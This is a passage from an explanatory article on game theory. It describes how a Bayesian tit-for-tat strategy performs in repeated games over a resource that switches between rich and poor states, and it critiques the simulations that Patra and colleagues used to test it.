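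The player first treats all combinations of these probabilities as equally likely. After each round, the player uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the combinations that fit the partner's latest move, then adopts the most probable one as their own strategy for the next round. This version of tit-for-tat copies the partner's apparent strategy instead of the last move. In principle, a single slip by a partner with a long cooperative record should provoke less retaliation.

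Learning takes time, and the games last ten rounds on average, with a 90% chance of continuing after each round. Cooperation is also far more valuable than in Mondal and Chakraborty's model. Its benefit is 10 times its cost in the rich state and twice its cost in the poor one.

Patra and colleagues tested Bayesian tit-for-tat against 1,296 reactive strategies, including some that forgive at random. In each situation, a strategy cooperated with one of six probabilities from 0 to 1. Under joint and assisted recovery, a population of Bayesian players could keep out any strategy that returned cooperation in the rich state at most 40% of the time. Under automatic recovery, it could keep out any strategy that cooperated in the rich state at most 60% of the time after either move by the other player.

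Bayesian players did worse against more cooperative strategies. Under joint recovery, unconditional cooperators could invade a Bayesian population, as could players who were strict in the rich state. Once unconditional cooperators are common, constant defectors can invade too. Bayesian players are vulnerable because they sometimes defect against each other while each is still trying to learn from the other. Nearly all reactive strategies that always returned cooperation in the rich state could keep Bayesian players out under joint recovery, including those that forgave some defections at random.

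Patra and colleagues then simulated evolution starting from a population that always defected. Adding Bayesian tit-for-tat raised cooperation under all three patterns and kept the resource rich more of the time. Under assisted recovery, the gain was small unless half of all new strategies were Bayesian. Otherwise, a strategy of doing the opposite of the partner's last move in the rich state and playing tit-for-tat in the poor state could become more common than Bayesian tit-for-tat.

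The competition in these simulations was weak, however. To isolate the effect of Bayesian players, the researchers left out every strategy that used tit-for-tat or always cooperated in the rich state. The eight remaining rivals all defected in response to cooperation in that state, so none could have kept a rich resource rich. The simulations show that Bayesian tit-for-tat can establish cooperation among such players, but not that it would outperform a simple strategy that returns cooperation and sometimes forgives.
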